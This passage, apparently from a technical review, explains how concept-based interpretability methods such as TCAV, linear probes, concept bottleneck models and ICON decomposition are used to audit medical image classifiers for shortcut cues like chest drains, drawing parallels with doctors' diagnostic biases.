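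The researchers divided the residents into a higher-knowledge and a lower-knowledge group. The two groups did about equally well on cases without a distracting feature, but when a case had one, the higher-knowledge group was less likely to give the diagnosis that the feature suggested. A test that used only cases without such features would have missed this difference, just as a routine test set can fail to distinguish a classifier that relies on drains from one that does not.

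The residents' behaviour would not have revealed it either. Both groups took longer and were less confident when a distracting feature was present, which suggests that they noticed a difficulty. But the groups did not differ significantly in time or confidence on those cases. Extra thought seems to help only doctors who know what to look for, which fits the earlier finding that reflection helped residents but not students.

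The researchers could not assign knowledge at random, so the higher-knowledge residents may have differed in other ways too. An earlier trial, *‘Immunising’ physicians against availability bias in diagnostic reasoning* (Mamede, de Carvalho-Filho and colleagues, 2020), avoided this problem by randomly assigning what residents were taught. It recruited 91 residents from eight Brazilian teaching hospitals and gave each a two-hour exercise on diseases that cause either chronic diarrhoea or jaundice. The residents diagnosed cases, listed the findings that distinguish one disease from another, and compared their lists with those of experts.

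A week later, each resident read a case labelled as either inflammatory bowel disease, which causes diarrhoea, or viral hepatitis, which causes jaundice. The residents then diagnosed six new cases, three that resembled the bowel disease and three that resembled hepatitis, but all six had other causes. The researchers expected residents to confuse the new cases with the disease they had just read about, unless their earlier exercise had covered diseases of that kind.

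On cases that resembled the disease they had just seen, residents with the relevant training scored an average of 0.40 out of 1, compared with 0.24 for the others. On the remaining cases, the trained residents scored 0.36 and the others 0.41, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The training seems to have protected residents from the misleading example without making them better at diagnosis overall. The experiment did not test whether the protection lasts beyond a week.

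This trial tested availability bias, so the misleading influence was a recent case rather than a finding in the patient being diagnosed. The nearest equivalent for a classifier would be to change its training data and keep the test images the same.

These results seem to conflict with the reviews of past errors. Graber and colleagues found that inadequate knowledge was an uncommon cause, and Croskerry and Campbell found definite knowledge gaps in only five of their 30 cases. Norman (2024), by contrast, argues in *Dual process models* that errors come from a lack of access to the right knowledge, not from faulty processing.

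Part of the disagreement is probably about what counts as knowledge. Croskerry and Campbell distinguish a doctor who does not know about a disease from one who knows it well but never considers it, and they attribute the second doctor's error to bias. The 2024 experiment measured whether residents knew the findings that separate a disease from others that resemble it. A doctor could know a disease reasonably well and still lack this more specific knowledge. A reviewer might then label the error "anchoring" when teaching the distinguishing findings would have prevented it.

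The name given to an error affects what people do about it. Mamede and colleagues note in their report on the 2020 trial that courses teaching doctors to recognise biases have raised awareness but largely failed to improve performance. An audit of a classifier can go wrong in the same way if it gives a fault a plausible name that doesn't lead to a working fix.

### Matching doctors' errors to model faults

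Several types of diagnostic error have a rough equivalent in an image classifier, and each calls for a different check.

| Error in a doctor | Nearest fault in an image classifier | How to check for it |
|---|---|---|
| Misjudging the salience of a finding | The output gives a salient cue too much weight | Change the cue and keep the rest of the image the same |
| Failing to consider the right diagnosis | The output gives core evidence too little weight | Change the signs of disease and keep the cue the same |
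| Not knowing which findings separate similar diseases | The model does not encode those findings | Try to read them from the activations with a linear probe |
| Availability bias | The model predicts a disease too often because it was common in the training data | Compare predicted and actual rates among new patients |
| Anchoring or premature closure | No equivalent | — |

One wrong answer could fit several rows. If a classifier misses a pneumothorax (collapsed lung) in a patient without a drain, it may have treated the absence of a drain as strong evidence of health, or it may never have learned what a small pneumothorax looks like. An auditor might look only at the missed cases, notice that none has a drain, and conclude that the model relies on drains. That auditor is in the same position as a reviewer who knows that the diagnosis was wrong. It is safer to choose the cue before looking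 at the errors, and to vary it in both correctly and incorrectly classified images.

Reflection helped the residents but not the students, and rescaling a classifier's output has a similar limit. Rescaling helped Kina and Petersen's classifier on the misaligned group, but it could not have helped a network that had never learned the signs of the disease. The parallel is only partial, because the residents corrected themselves, while people had to correct the classifier.

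The comparison with doctors fails for anything that depends on time. A standard image classifier receives the whole X-ray at once, so it has no early or late findings and cannot show the position effect from the 2014 experiment. It also does not form a first hypothesis and then defend it against later evidence. Language models do read a case in order, and Schmidt, Rotgans and Mamede compared ChatGPT with residents in *Bias sensitivity in diagnostic decision making*. A classifier also does not decide which tests to order or whether to follow them up, but failures in ordering and follow-up belong to the largest group of errors that Schiff and colleagues recorded.

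Distracting features also mislead in a different way from shortcuts. A doctor who wrongly blames a statin for a patient's weakness gives too much weight to a link that still holds, since statins can damage muscle in any hospital. A classifier that relies on drains may weight them correctly for its training data, but their link to the diagnosis is much weaker in an emergency department.

Classifiers are easier to test than people in one respect, because an auditor can run the same classifier on both versions of an image and see exactly how the output changes. A doctor who has diagnosed a case will remember it, so the researchers had to show different versions to different residents and compare averages. Doctors can only try to imagine the comparison, and Patient Safety Solutions' newsletter *Patient Safety Tip of the Week* advises them to ask whether they would think differently if a particular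 finding were absent.

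## How concept attribution scores a cue

An auditor who cannot edit a drain out of an X-ray can still estimate how the classifier's output would change if its internal state moved towards "drain". Kim and colleagues based Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV) on this idea, and most later methods in this section modify TCAV.

### The steps of TCAV

Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a pneumothorax classifier depends on chest drains.

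1. The auditor collects X-rays that show a drain and a comparison set, usually of random X-rays. Neither set has to come from the training data. Kim and colleagues sometimes needed only 30 pictures of a concept.
2. The auditor runs both sets through the model and records the activations at one layer.
3. A linear classifier learns to separate the activations of the two sets. Its boundary is a hyperplane, the many-dimensional equivalent of a straight line across a page.
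4. The vector perpendicular to this boundary, pointing towards the drain examples and scaled to length 1, is the CAV.
5. For each X-ray labelled "pneumothorax", the auditor calculates how fast the model's pneumothorax output rises as the activations move along the CAV.
6. The TCAV score is the share of these X-rays for which the output rises.

Let f(x) be the activations of image x at the chosen layer, and let v be the CAV. Let h be the rest of the network, which turns those activations into a raw score for the class, before any conversion to a probability. The *sensitivity* of image x to the concept is the directional derivative of h along v:

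S(x) = lim (ε → 0) [h(f(x) + εv) − h(f(x))] / ε = ∇h(f(x)) · v

The gradient ∇h lists how fast the output rises with each activation. The score for the class is:

TCAV = (number of class images with S(x) > 0) / (number of class images)

Consider a layer with only two activations. For one X-ray, the gradient is (0.8, −0.2), so the output rises with the first activation and falls slightly with the second. The CAV for "drain" is (0.6, 0.8). The sensitivity is then:

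S = 0.8 × 0.6 + (−0.2) × 0.8 = 0.48 − 0.16 = 0.32

Moving the activations a distance of 0.1 towards "drain" would raise the output by about 0.032. If the auditor computes the sensitivity for each of 100 pneumothorax X-rays and 70 of the values are positive, the TCAV score is 0.70.

This means that a small move towards "drain" would raise the pneumothorax output for 70 of the 100 X-rays. It does not mean that drains account for 70% of the output, or that removing them would change 70 diagnoses. A score near 1 means that moving towards the concept raises the class output for almost every image, a score near 0 means that it does so for almost none, and 0.5 means that the effect has no consistent direction.

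Kim and colleagues tried the method on a model that grades diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease caused by diabetes. A type of aneurysm that is diagnostic of a higher grade had a fairly high score for the mild grade. The model also often graded mild cases as moderate, and the doctor they consulted said she wanted it to give the aneurysms less weight for mild disease. The score identified a possible cause of the errors, but it took a doctor to judge that the model was using the aneurysms wrongly.

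### Testing the score against chance

Any two sets of images will produce a CAV, even if both are random. Kim and colleagues therefore train the CAV repeatedly, typically 500 times, with a new batch of random images each time. They use a two-sided t-test to check whether the average score differs from 0.5, with a stricter threshold to correct for multiple testing. In one layer of an image network, the concept "dotted" had a high score for zebras but failed this test.

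*Best of both worlds* (Schrouff, Baur and colleagues, 2021) points out that the published code runs a slightly different test, comparing the concept's scores with scores from random CAVs, which use random images in place of the concept examples. This seems the better check. The concept examples stay the same from run to run, so 30 arbitrary photographs could produce consistent scores well away from 0.5 just because they happen to have something in common. Random CAVs show how far from 0.5 the scores for a meaningless concept tend to fall.

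Passing either test does not make a concept important. If the scores from 500 runs have a standard deviation of 0.10, their average has a standard error of about 0.0045. An average of 0.52 would then be more than four standard errors from 0.5, which is highly statistically significant, even though the concept's effect has almost no consistent direction.

The choice of random images also affects the score. Wenkmann and Garreau (2025), in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, warn that the same analysis can give a TCAV score of 0.7 in one run and 0.5 in another. They proved that the variance of the CAV falls in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of random images. However, the variance of the TCAV score often stopped falling as N grew, because some images have a sensitivity so close to zero that a tiny change in the CAV can flip its sign. They recommend splitting the random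 images among several runs and averaging the scores.

Schnoor, Said and colleagues (2026), in *α-TCAV*, recommend using all the images to train one CAV and replacing each image's yes-or-no vote with a graded one:

vote = Φ(S(x) / τ)

Here τ is the standard deviation of S(x) across different samples of examples, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Under the paper's assumptions, the vote is the probability that the true sensitivity is positive. If τ is 0.4, a sensitivity of 0.32 gives a vote of 0.79, while a sensitivity of 0.02 gives 0.52. A less steep version of the vote gives the same average result as splitting the images, with no more variance, so splitting seems justified only for yes-or-no votes.

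A graded vote still doesn't measure the size of the effect. As the auditor adds examples, τ shrinks, and even a tiny positive sensitivity eventually gets a vote close to 1.

### What the sign count discards

TCAV uses only the sign of each sensitivity. Suppose the sensitivity is +0.01 for 70 X-rays and −1.00 for the other 30. The score is 0.70, which suggests that drains usually raise the output, but the average sensitivity is −0.29.

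TCAV therefore cannot distinguish a model that gives the drain its proper weight from one that gives it too much. If both models add up the evidence, the sensitivity is positive for every image in each, and both score 1.00. In many classifiers, only a linear step separates the last hidden layer from the output, so the gradient at that layer is also the same for every image, and the score can only be 0 or 1.

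Schrouff and colleagues demonstrated the problem by training a small network to tell horizontal bars from vertical ones. The bars were red or green, with colour unrelated to orientation, and the network classified every test picture correctly. The sensitivities for colour were smaller than those for orientation, but colour was still significant under TCAV in two of the three layers.

Kim and colleagues acknowledged that a measure could include the size of the sensitivities. *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models* does this by summing the sensitivities over all the images instead of counting their signs. This would distinguish a model that weights the drain properly from one that overweights it, although positive and negative effects can cancel out. The sum also has no natural scale, which Schrouff and colleagues give as the reason TCAV counts signs.

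### Linear probes

An auditor who stops after the third step of TCAV has a linear probe. The result is the probe's accuracy on held-out examples, and the auditor needs labelled examples and activations but no gradients. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, compare probes to thermometers placed throughout the network, because they take measurements without affecting the model. For a layer with activations a, the probe's prediction is:

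softmax(Wa + b)

Training adjusts only the probe's own weights W and b, and the softmax function turns the results into probabilities.

A probe's accuracy shows only whether the model encodes a concept, so *Bias Analysis of L2 Speaking Assessment Systems Using Concept Activation Vectors* (2026) uses the gradient to test whether the concept affects a speaker's predicted score.

Even an untrained network can encode a lot of information. Alain and Bengio attached probes to a small network for recognising handwritten digits before training it, and found that its random layers reduced the probes' error from 8% to 2%. High probe accuracy for "drain" may therefore show only that drains are easy to see.

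Probes can also overfit. Some early layers of Inception v3, a standard image network, have a few million activations per image, far more than the number of labelled X-rays an auditor is likely to have. Alain and Bengio suggest using a random subset of the activations or pooling them across the image.

### CAVs that follow the signal

The direction that best separates two sets of activations may differ from the direction in which the concept moves them. Suppose a drain raises the first of two activations by 1 and leaves the second unchanged, while the X-ray's exposure raises or lowers both by the same amount. The best separator subtracts the second activation from the first, which cancels out the effect of exposure. The CAV is therefore about (0.71, −0.71), although the drain moves the activations along (1, 0).

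The difference can reverse the sign of the sensitivity. If the gradient is (0.2, 0.8), adding a drain raises the output by 0.2. But the sensitivity along the separator's CAV is 0.2 × 0.71 − 0.8 × 0.71 ≈ −0.42, so TCAV would count this image as evidence that drains lower the output.

Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *Navigating Neural Space*, propose a *signal* CAV, which they call a pattern-based CAV. It uses the covariance between each activation and the concept label t:

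v ∝ cov(f(x), t)

When the label is either "present" or "absent", this is the average activation with the concept minus the average activation without it. In the example, this difference is (1, 0), because the exposure averages out.

To test this, they inserted artifacts such as timestamps into images and measured the true direction from the resulting change in activations. In VGG16, an older image network, signal CAVs were closer to this direction in all 13 convolutional layers. The usual CAVs separated the two sets better, so they remain a good choice for detecting whether an image contains the concept.

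Pahde and colleagues also generated pictures of birds in ten classes, each defined by a single part, such as the wings or beak. A model has to use that part, so the part's TCAV score should be far from 0.5. Signal CAVs gave the most extreme scores possible in all three networks tested. The usual CAVs did so in only one, and in VGG16 their scores sometimes indicated that the wings had a negative influence.

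A signal CAV needs the same data as an ordinary CAV and is also used to assess whether the model relies on a concept. Its own weakness is that an average difference includes anything else that differs between patients with and without drains. Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026) found in *ICON decomposition* that probes and both kinds of CAV can give importance to a concept the model doesn't use if it is correlated with the outcome or with another concept.

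CAVs can also help an auditor improve the labels. Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues (2025), in *Ensuring Medical AI Safety*, multiply an image's activations by the CAV to get a score for how strongly the image expresses the concept:

concept score = v · f(x)

People then inspect the high-scoring images, correct the labels and fit the CAV again. This could help with automatic drain labels, because some of them are wrong. The score measures only how strongly the model encodes the cue in a single image.

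### Scores for a single prediction

A doctor who questions a diagnosis needs to know how much the drain contributed to it. Sensitivity is a poor guide because it measures only the effect of a very small change. Schrouff and colleagues note that sensitivity would not show whether the output rises from 0.90 to 0.92 or from 0.1 to 0.9 in the direction of the concept.

They combine CAVs with *integrated gradients*, a method that adds up the gradient along a path from an uninformative baseline, such as a black image, to the actual image. For an image with activations a and a baseline with activations a′, their score is:

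ICS = [(a − a′) · v] × (average sensitivity between a′ and a)

The first part measures how far the image lies from the baseline in the direction of the concept. One useful baseline is the image's own activations with some of the concept removed, a′ = a − λv, where λ is the amount removed. The formula then reduces to:

ICS = h(a) − h(a − λv)

Concept attribution scores a cue as the output minus the output after removing part of the "drain" direction. If the sensitivity stays at 0.32 and the auditor removes 2 units, the raw score falls by 0.64. This would lower the pneumothorax probability from 90% to about 83% for one X-ray, and from 50% to about 35% for another. TCAV would count each image as one positive vote.

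In the experiment with coloured bars, this score correctly showed no significant effect of colour. Averaging it over many images gives a class-wide score that retains the size of the effect. However, the result depends on which baseline the auditor chooses. The score is the closest concept attribution comes to a counterfactual test, but it changes the activations instead of the X-ray. A real X-ray without a drain might produce quite different activations.

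### Models that predict through named concepts

The methods so far examine a finished model. A *concept bottleneck model* has the concepts built in. One part of it, g, predicts the named concepts from the image, and another part, f, predicts the answer from those concepts alone:

prediction = f(g(x))

In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) built a two-part model that grades knee arthritis from X-rays. The first part, g, predicts ten concepts, such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space, and the second, f, predicts the grade from those concepts. They tried training the two parts independently, training f on g's predictions, and training both together. The jointly trained model had an average error of 0.418 on a four-level scale, slightly better than a standard network's 0.441. When identifying 200 bird species, a jointly trained model got 19.9% of photographs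 wrong, compared with 17.5% for a standard network.

The main advantage for an audit is that the auditor can change one predicted concept and see how the answer changes. If "drain" is on the list, the auditor can switch it from present to absent and measure exactly how much f relies on it. Koh and colleagues point out that a probe doesn't allow this, because nobody knows how to change an ordinary network's activations so that only one concept changes.

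But g can take shortcuts too. It might use a drain to predict that the edge of a collapsed lung is visible. Switching off the "drain" concept would not change that prediction, so the test would miss g's reliance on the drain. Koh and colleagues tested something similar by giving each bird species its own kind of background in the training images and shuffling the backgrounds in the test images. The standard network misclassified 63% of the test images, and the jointly trained bottleneck misclassified 48%. They attribute the improvement to concepts such as wing colour, which appeared against many backgrounds because several species share them. An error of 48% is still high, and they warn that a different list of concepts might not help.

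The concept predictions can also carry hidden information, a problem known as *leakage*. Many bottleneck models pass probabilities to f, and *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (Park, 2026) explains that joint training can lead these to encode information about the answer beyond whether the concept is present. Passing only "present" or "absent" is one remedy, but it often makes the model somewhat less accurate.

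In a standard bottleneck, correcting one concept leaves the others unchanged, even when they usually occur together. Park's model updates the others too, which made corrections more effective on all four datasets tested. To measure reliance, though, the auditor should hold the other concepts fixed. Otherwise, the change in output combines the effect of the drain with the effects of everything that tends to accompany it.

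The developer has to choose the concepts in advance and label them throughout the training data. Some newer versions avoid the labelling. One uses a language model to suggest concepts and then scores them with CLIP, a model trained on images and text, so its concepts are only as reliable as CLIP. Another converts an existing network by projecting its activations onto CAVs and fitting a new linear classifier. The result is a new model, so auditing it does not establish what the original relied on.

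### What the auditor has to supply

| Method | What it requires | What the result addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | A named cue, labelled examples and activations | Whether a layer encodes the cue |
| TCAV, with an ordinary or signal CAV | The same, plus images of the class and gradients | Reliance: whether the output tends to rise as the activations move towards the cue |
| CAV with integrated gradients | The same as TCAV, plus a baseline | Reliance: how much the cue's direction contributes to one output |
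| Concept bottleneck model | A list of concepts, usually with labels throughout the training data, and control over training | Reliance: how much the final step depends on each predicted concept |

None of these results addresses whether the reliance is legitimate.

Which method a hospital can use may depend on its access to the model. Probes and CAVs work on a trained model and do not require its original training data, so a hospital could use its own labelled X-rays to audit a classifier it has bought. Neither method is possible if the supplier lets the hospital submit images and receive diagnoses but not see the activations. The hospital could still run a counterfactual test if it can obtain suitable pairs of images.

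## Why a concept score can flag a cue the model does not use, or miss one it does

A concept score can flag a chest drain that the model ignores, or miss one that the model relies on. Probes and CAVs are prone to both errors because they learn each concept separately, from a limited set of labelled images, and represent it as a single direction in one layer.

### Cues that are encoded but not used

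A linear probe can detect a concept from activations that the network's own final layer does not use, so its success does not show that the network uses the concept. Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2021) make this point in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in image-based models for disease detection* about an earlier study of networks trained to detect disease in chest X-rays. That study found that the networks also encoded patients' race and concluded that they were likely to use race in their decisions, but its evidence came from what was in effect a linear probe.

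Glocker and colleagues use a network that sorts coloured shapes by colour to illustrate how a probe can detect information the network does not use. If the network's last hidden layer has two features, one weighting of them might give the colour and another the shape. A probe would then identify the shapes perfectly, even though shape has no effect on the network's answer. They compare such a probe to a medical test with 100% sensitivity and unknown specificity. A negative result is more informative because the final layer only adds up weighted activations. If no weighted sum can distinguish images with a drain from images without one, the output cannot either.

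The same gap exists in human vision. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) cites evidence that researchers can decode an object's category from activity across much of the visual system, but that only some of this activity predicts how people categorise the object.

TCAV should avoid flagging a cue the model does not use, because the sensitivity is zero along any direction that does not affect the output. But this only helps if the CAV for "drain" points towards drains and nothing else.

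### Cues that occur together

Suppose a model ignores drains, and nearly every X-ray with a drain in the auditing dataset also shows a pneumothorax. The images with and without drains then differ mainly in whether they show the disease, which the model encodes strongly. A classifier trained to separate them will probably find the direction for pneumothorax. Moving along this "drain" direction raises the pneumothorax output, so TCAV gives drains a high score.

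Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025), in *Probing the Probes*, measured how much probes depend on such associations. For example, they trained a probe to detect horses, collected images without horses that it misclassified as containing them, and trained a second "horse" probe with only those images as positive examples. Across 148 everyday concepts, the second probes identified the real concept with 74% accuracy, compared with 81% for ordinary probes and 50% for chance. Some of the second probes' accuracy may reflect real similarity, since a cow looks a lot like a horse. But the ordinary probe for cars also responded to roads and vegetation.

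Concept scores can also confuse correlated concepts. Erogullari and colleagues (reviewed by Rane and colleagues) learned CAVs for "beard" and "necktie" from photographs in which both appeared almost exclusively on men. The two CAVs pointed in nearly the same direction, and steering a generative model towards "necktie" also added facial hair.

Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Explainability*, created pictures of coloured shapes in which only triangles could be red. They trained a network to recognise striped triangles, and "red" received a high TCAV score. They consider this a false alarm because the network found every striped triangle in the test set, whatever its colour. But the network could have treated red as extra evidence for a triangle without making any mistakes, because every red shape was a triangle. Showing it a red striped square would have been a better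 test.

The same problem affects networks trained to predict concepts, such as those in concept bottleneck models. In *Concept Correlation and Its Effects on Concept-Based Models*, Heidemann, Monnet and Roscher (2023) erased a bird's bill from a photograph, but the model still confidently predicted the bill's colour, length and shape. Two of these predictions stayed confident even after the researchers erased the whole head.

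They then generated scenes of simple 3D shapes to control the correlations. In one training set, a torus (a ring) and an icosphere (a ball with flat faces) always appeared together or not at all. On test images where the two shapes were independent, the model detected the torus with 99.5% accuracy and the icosphere with 43.1%. It had learned to use the torus as a sign of the icosphere. With the full training set, this became a problem only at correlations of about 0.9 or more, but the threshold was lower with less training data.

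As with other shortcuts, ordinary test accuracy did not reveal the fault. Heidemann and colleagues recommend two other checks. One compares accuracy on images with both concepts or neither to accuracy on images with only one. The other is a counterfactual test that removes the concept. The two checks can give conflicting results. In a model for traffic signs, the accuracy comparison suggested that the model had not properly learned the digit 2. But erasing a 2 changed the predictions for both 1 and 2, while erasing a 1 changed neither by much.

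This matters even for an auditor who does not use a bottleneck model. If a network supplies the drain labels, as in Kina and Petersen's study, that network may have learned to treat signs of pneumothorax as evidence of a drain. Its mistakes would then strengthen the correlation between drains and pneumothorax in the auditing dataset.

### The auditor's choice of images and concepts

Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, explained one scene classifier using two public collections of labelled photographs, ADE20k and Pascal. They used a simple method that predicts the classifier's output from the labelled concepts. Its explanation for "hockey arena" was grandstands, goals, ice rinks and scoreboards with ADE20k, but playthings and roads with Pascal.

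CAVs also depended on the image collection used to learn them. The researchers learned CAVs for the same 32 concepts from each collection. The CAVs detected their concepts well, but the average cosine similarity between a concept's two CAVs was below 0.1, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. One likely reason is that the collections differ in content. For example, dogs appear in 12% of the Pascal images and 0.5% of the ADE20k images.

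Ramaswamy and colleagues suggest auditing with images that resemble the training data. But in a shortcut audit, such images will also have the same correlation between drains and pneumothorax, which can produce a false alarm.

A CAV also depends on the images chosen to represent the absence of the concept. Nicolson and colleagues audited a melanoma classifier for features that dermatologists look for, such as irregular blood vessels. With random skin images as the comparison set, the CAVs were only 50–65% accurate. Images that experts had labelled as lacking the feature raised this to 60–75%, but the CAVs for "regular" and "irregular" blood vessels then pointed in slightly similar directions, probably because they shared a comparison set. The researchers concluded that neither version gave meaningful scores for the medical features.

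In the same model, CAVs for possible shortcuts, such as rulers and dark corners, were 80–90% accurate. An audit may therefore measure salient cues fairly well and core evidence badly, making it hard to tell which the model relies on more.

Ramaswamy and colleagues found that concepts are often harder to learn than the classes they are meant to explain. One method explained the class "bathroom" using toilets, showers, countertops, bathtubs and screen doors, all of which were harder to detect than bathrooms. A model that detects bathrooms better than it detects toilets may well be using something else to recognise bathrooms. The comparison somewhat favoured the classes, though, because a whole network had been trained to recognise them, while only a linear classifier on existing features had been trained to recognise the concepts.

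They also tested how many concepts people can use. They showed 125 people recruited online either explanations with 8, 16 or 32 concepts or a set of example images. People who saw concepts marked which ones were present in a photograph, and everyone guessed which of four classes the model had predicted.

| Explanation | Concepts in the image that people recognised | Correct guesses of the model's prediction |
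|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 71.7% | 64.8% |
| 16 concepts | 61.0% | 63.2% |
| 32 concepts | 56.8% | 63.6% |
| Example images | — | 60.0% |

Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend a limit of 32 concepts because 82% of their participants preferred 8, 16 or 32, and only 6% preferred 64. The limit mostly reflects preference, since people guessed the model's prediction about equally well with 8 concepts and with 32. The researchers also note that developers debugging a model might accept more complexity. An auditor can still score hundreds of concepts and report only the most important ones.

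### Layers that disagree

TCAV gave contradictory results for rulers in Nicolson and colleagues' melanoma classifier. In one layer, the TCAV score was above the level expected by chance, suggesting that rulers made a melanoma prediction more likely. In a later layer, it was below that level, suggesting the opposite. The accuracy of the two CAVs differed by less than one percentage point, so there was no good reason to trust one layer over the other.

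Two CAVs in different layers can provably have exactly the same effect on the output only if the part of the network between those layers is linear, apart from a component that repeats each time the activations shift by the first CAV. Real networks are very unlikely to meet this condition. Two "ruler" CAVs from different layers therefore probably represent different aspects of rulers, and their scores measure slightly different things.

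In an image network trained on ImageNet, the layers were evenly split on the direction of the effect for only 2.1% of concept-class pairs, and at least a quarter of the layers disagreed with the majority for 14%. High probe accuracy does not guarantee a good layer. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues found several late layers in which "dog" had no clear effect on the scores for dog breeds, which they attribute to poorly aligned CAVs.

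An auditor who tests many layers but reports only one can pick the layer that gives the result they want. Nicolson and colleagues recommend making concept activation vectors for several layers and treating the result as inconclusive if the results differ between layers.

### Cues that have no single direction or no name

A network can encode a concept in a way that no single direction captures. Suppose one activation is +1 for a drain on the left side of the chest, −1 for a drain on the right, and 0 without a drain. If the two sides are equally common, the average activation is 0 both with and without a drain, so the signal CAV is zero. The next layer could still detect a drain on either side by taking the absolute value, and an audit of the earlier layer would then miss a cue that the model relies on.

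Low probe accuracy is a warning sign, but the layer may either not encode the concept at all or encode it non-linearly.

A shortcut that is missing from the auditor's list of concepts gets no score, and a correlated concept on the list may score highly instead. For example, if nobody has labelled drains, "patient lying down" might score highly because patients with drains are more often in bed. Finding unlabelled cues requires other methods, such as the automated concept discovery in *Representation Is Not Reliance*.

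### ICON decomposition

Rane and colleagues argue that many of these failures occur because probes and CAVs examine each concept separately. Their alternative, Independent Canonical Concept (ICON) decomposition, analyzes all the concepts together. It measures how much of the variation in a layer's activations each concept explains after accounting for the other concepts and the outcome.

The auditor first makes two tables with one row per image. Table H contains the layer's activations, and table C contains the labelled concepts and the outcome, such as the diagnosis. The auditor then rescales every column to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The calculation then has three steps.

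1. *Partial least squares* finds a weighted sum of the activations, Hu, and a weighted sum of the concepts and outcome, Cv, that vary together as much as possible. In symbols, it chooses weights u and v of length 1 to maximise cov(Hu, Cv). It subtracts what this pair explains and looks for another, stopping when a new pair would add less than 1%.
2. ICON calculates how much of the layer's variance each pair explains, then divides this among the original variables. It ranks them by their squared weights in v. The first variable gets all the variance it can explain by itself, and each later one gets only what it adds to those before it.
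3. ICON adds up each variable's share over all the pairs. Whatever remains is the unexplained share.

The result for each layer is a set of shares that add up to 1:

(shares of the concepts) + (share of the outcome) + (unexplained share) = 1

The sequential allocation in the second step is meant to prevent false alarms. If a model detects pneumothorax and ignores drains, the diagnosis will explain the activations best. Drains correlate with the diagnosis but explain nothing more about the activations, so they get a share close to zero.

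Because the shares have the same scale in every layer, an auditor can track a concept's share from layer to layer. If a cue's share is large in early layers but disappears before the output, the network has encoded the cue and then discarded it. A large unexplained share means either that important concepts are missing from the list or that the network encodes some of them non-linearly, but an auditor cannot tell which from ICON.

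### Tests with known answers

Rane and colleagues first tested ICON on simulated images of simple shapes. They trained 90 networks and considered 100 possible concepts, of which only 15 affected the images. To find a concept's true importance in a layer, they measured how much of the layer's variance came from changing that concept.

Each method's error is its *total variation distance*, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the true and estimated shares of importance. An error of 0.22 means the method assigned 22% of the total importance to the wrong variables.

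| Layer | ICON's error | Best other method's error |
|---|---|---|
| Second-to-last hidden layer | 0.34 | 0.52 |
| Last hidden layer | 0.22 | 0.39 |
| Output | 0.15 | 0.14 |

The other methods included probes, both kinds of CAV, and four standard statistical measures. Most of their error in the hidden layers came from scoring irrelevant concepts too high when they were correlated with relevant ones, or from scoring the shortcuts wrongly. Raising the correlation from 0 to 0.6 multiplied the linear probe's scores for irrelevant concepts by 8 to 12, but ICON's by no more than 1.2. ICON needed about 250 labelled images to reach its best accuracy. Partial R², a regression measure and the strongest of the other methods, needed about 5,000 to match it in the last hidden layer.

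The simulation favours ICON in one respect, because both the true answers and ICON's scores are shares of variance. Probes and CAVs use a different scale, which Rane and colleagues acknowledge accounts for some of their error. ICON also had no advantage at the output, where a score comes closest to measuring whether the model relies on a cue. The simulated shortcuts were independent of the true signal in the images, whereas drains usually accompany signs of disease.

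The second test used photographs of skin lesions. The researchers added a picture of a microscope lens to between 0% and 90% of the melanoma images and trained a network on each version. They then checked whether each method flagged the lens in the clean model, whose training images had no lens. As they raised the correlation between the lens and melanoma in the auditing dataset from 0.30 to 0.94, ICON's score for the lens stayed below 1% in the last two layers, while the linear probe's score rose to as much as 12%. These figures are percentages of the total importance given to the listed variables, excluding the unexplained share.

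A similar test used a timestamp that appeared mostly on images with the lens. The timestamp did not appear in any model's training data, and ICON again gave it a score below 1%. The signal CAV gave it about 9%, while the ordinary CAV's score ranged from 0.5% to 11% depending on the auditing dataset.

The expected score of zero in these tests is an assumption. A model that has never seen a lens has not learned to rely on one, but covering part of a photograph with a lens could still change its output. The researchers did not report a counterfactual test of whether it does.

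ICON did detect the lens when models had learned to use it. Its score at the output rose from about 0% for the clean model to 43% for the model trained with the most lenses. The accuracy that depended on the lens rose from 0.2 to 7.0 percentage points across the nine models trained with lenses.

The unexplained share was less helpful. It was about 80% or more in the hidden layers. At the output, it was about 55% for the clean model and 42% for a model that had learned the shortcut, so the clean model looked less well explained.

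### Two brain-scan models

Rane and colleagues also audited two models whose cues were unknown. One used brain scans of middle-aged and older people to distinguish binge drinkers from people who never binge, and was 60.0% accurate. At the output, ICON assigned sex a larger share than any other concept, and assigned binge drinking itself almost no share beyond what sex accounted for. A linear probe also ranked sex highly, but it flagged body mass index and past addiction too.

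To check this, the researchers trained a new model on data in which equal proportions of men and women were binge drinkers. Its accuracy was 53.3%, where chance is 50%. The correlation between sex and binge drinking in the original data, about 0.23, supports the same conclusion. If the groups were about the same size, guessing from sex alone would be right about 61.5% of the time, slightly more often than the original model was.

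The new model may still have found a weak sign of binge drinking, because 53.3% is a little over two standard errors above chance with about 1,200 people in the test set. Retraining tests what a model can learn from the data without the shortcut, so it supports ICON's finding about the original model but doesn't directly measure that model's reliance on sex.

The second model estimated people's age from brain scans, with an average error of 2.89 years. Researchers hope that the gap between estimated and actual age will reveal accelerated ageing. ICON attributed about 77% of the variance in the estimates to actual age and less than 1% to all the other listed concepts combined, leaving about 22% unexplained. But the linear probe ranked several of those other concepts highly, including employment status and sex.

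The researchers took the five concepts that each method ranked highest after age, eight in all, and ran two checks:

- *Out-of-distribution test:* They selected people so that the concept was no longer correlated with age, and compared the model's error with its error on a similar group in which the correlation remained. They could do this for six of the eight concepts, and found no significant difference for any of them.
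- *Conditional independence test:* They tested whether the model's estimate was still related to the concept after accounting for age and the other seven concepts. It was for three: the date of the scan, reaction time and frequency of drinking. These were the three that ICON had ranked highest.

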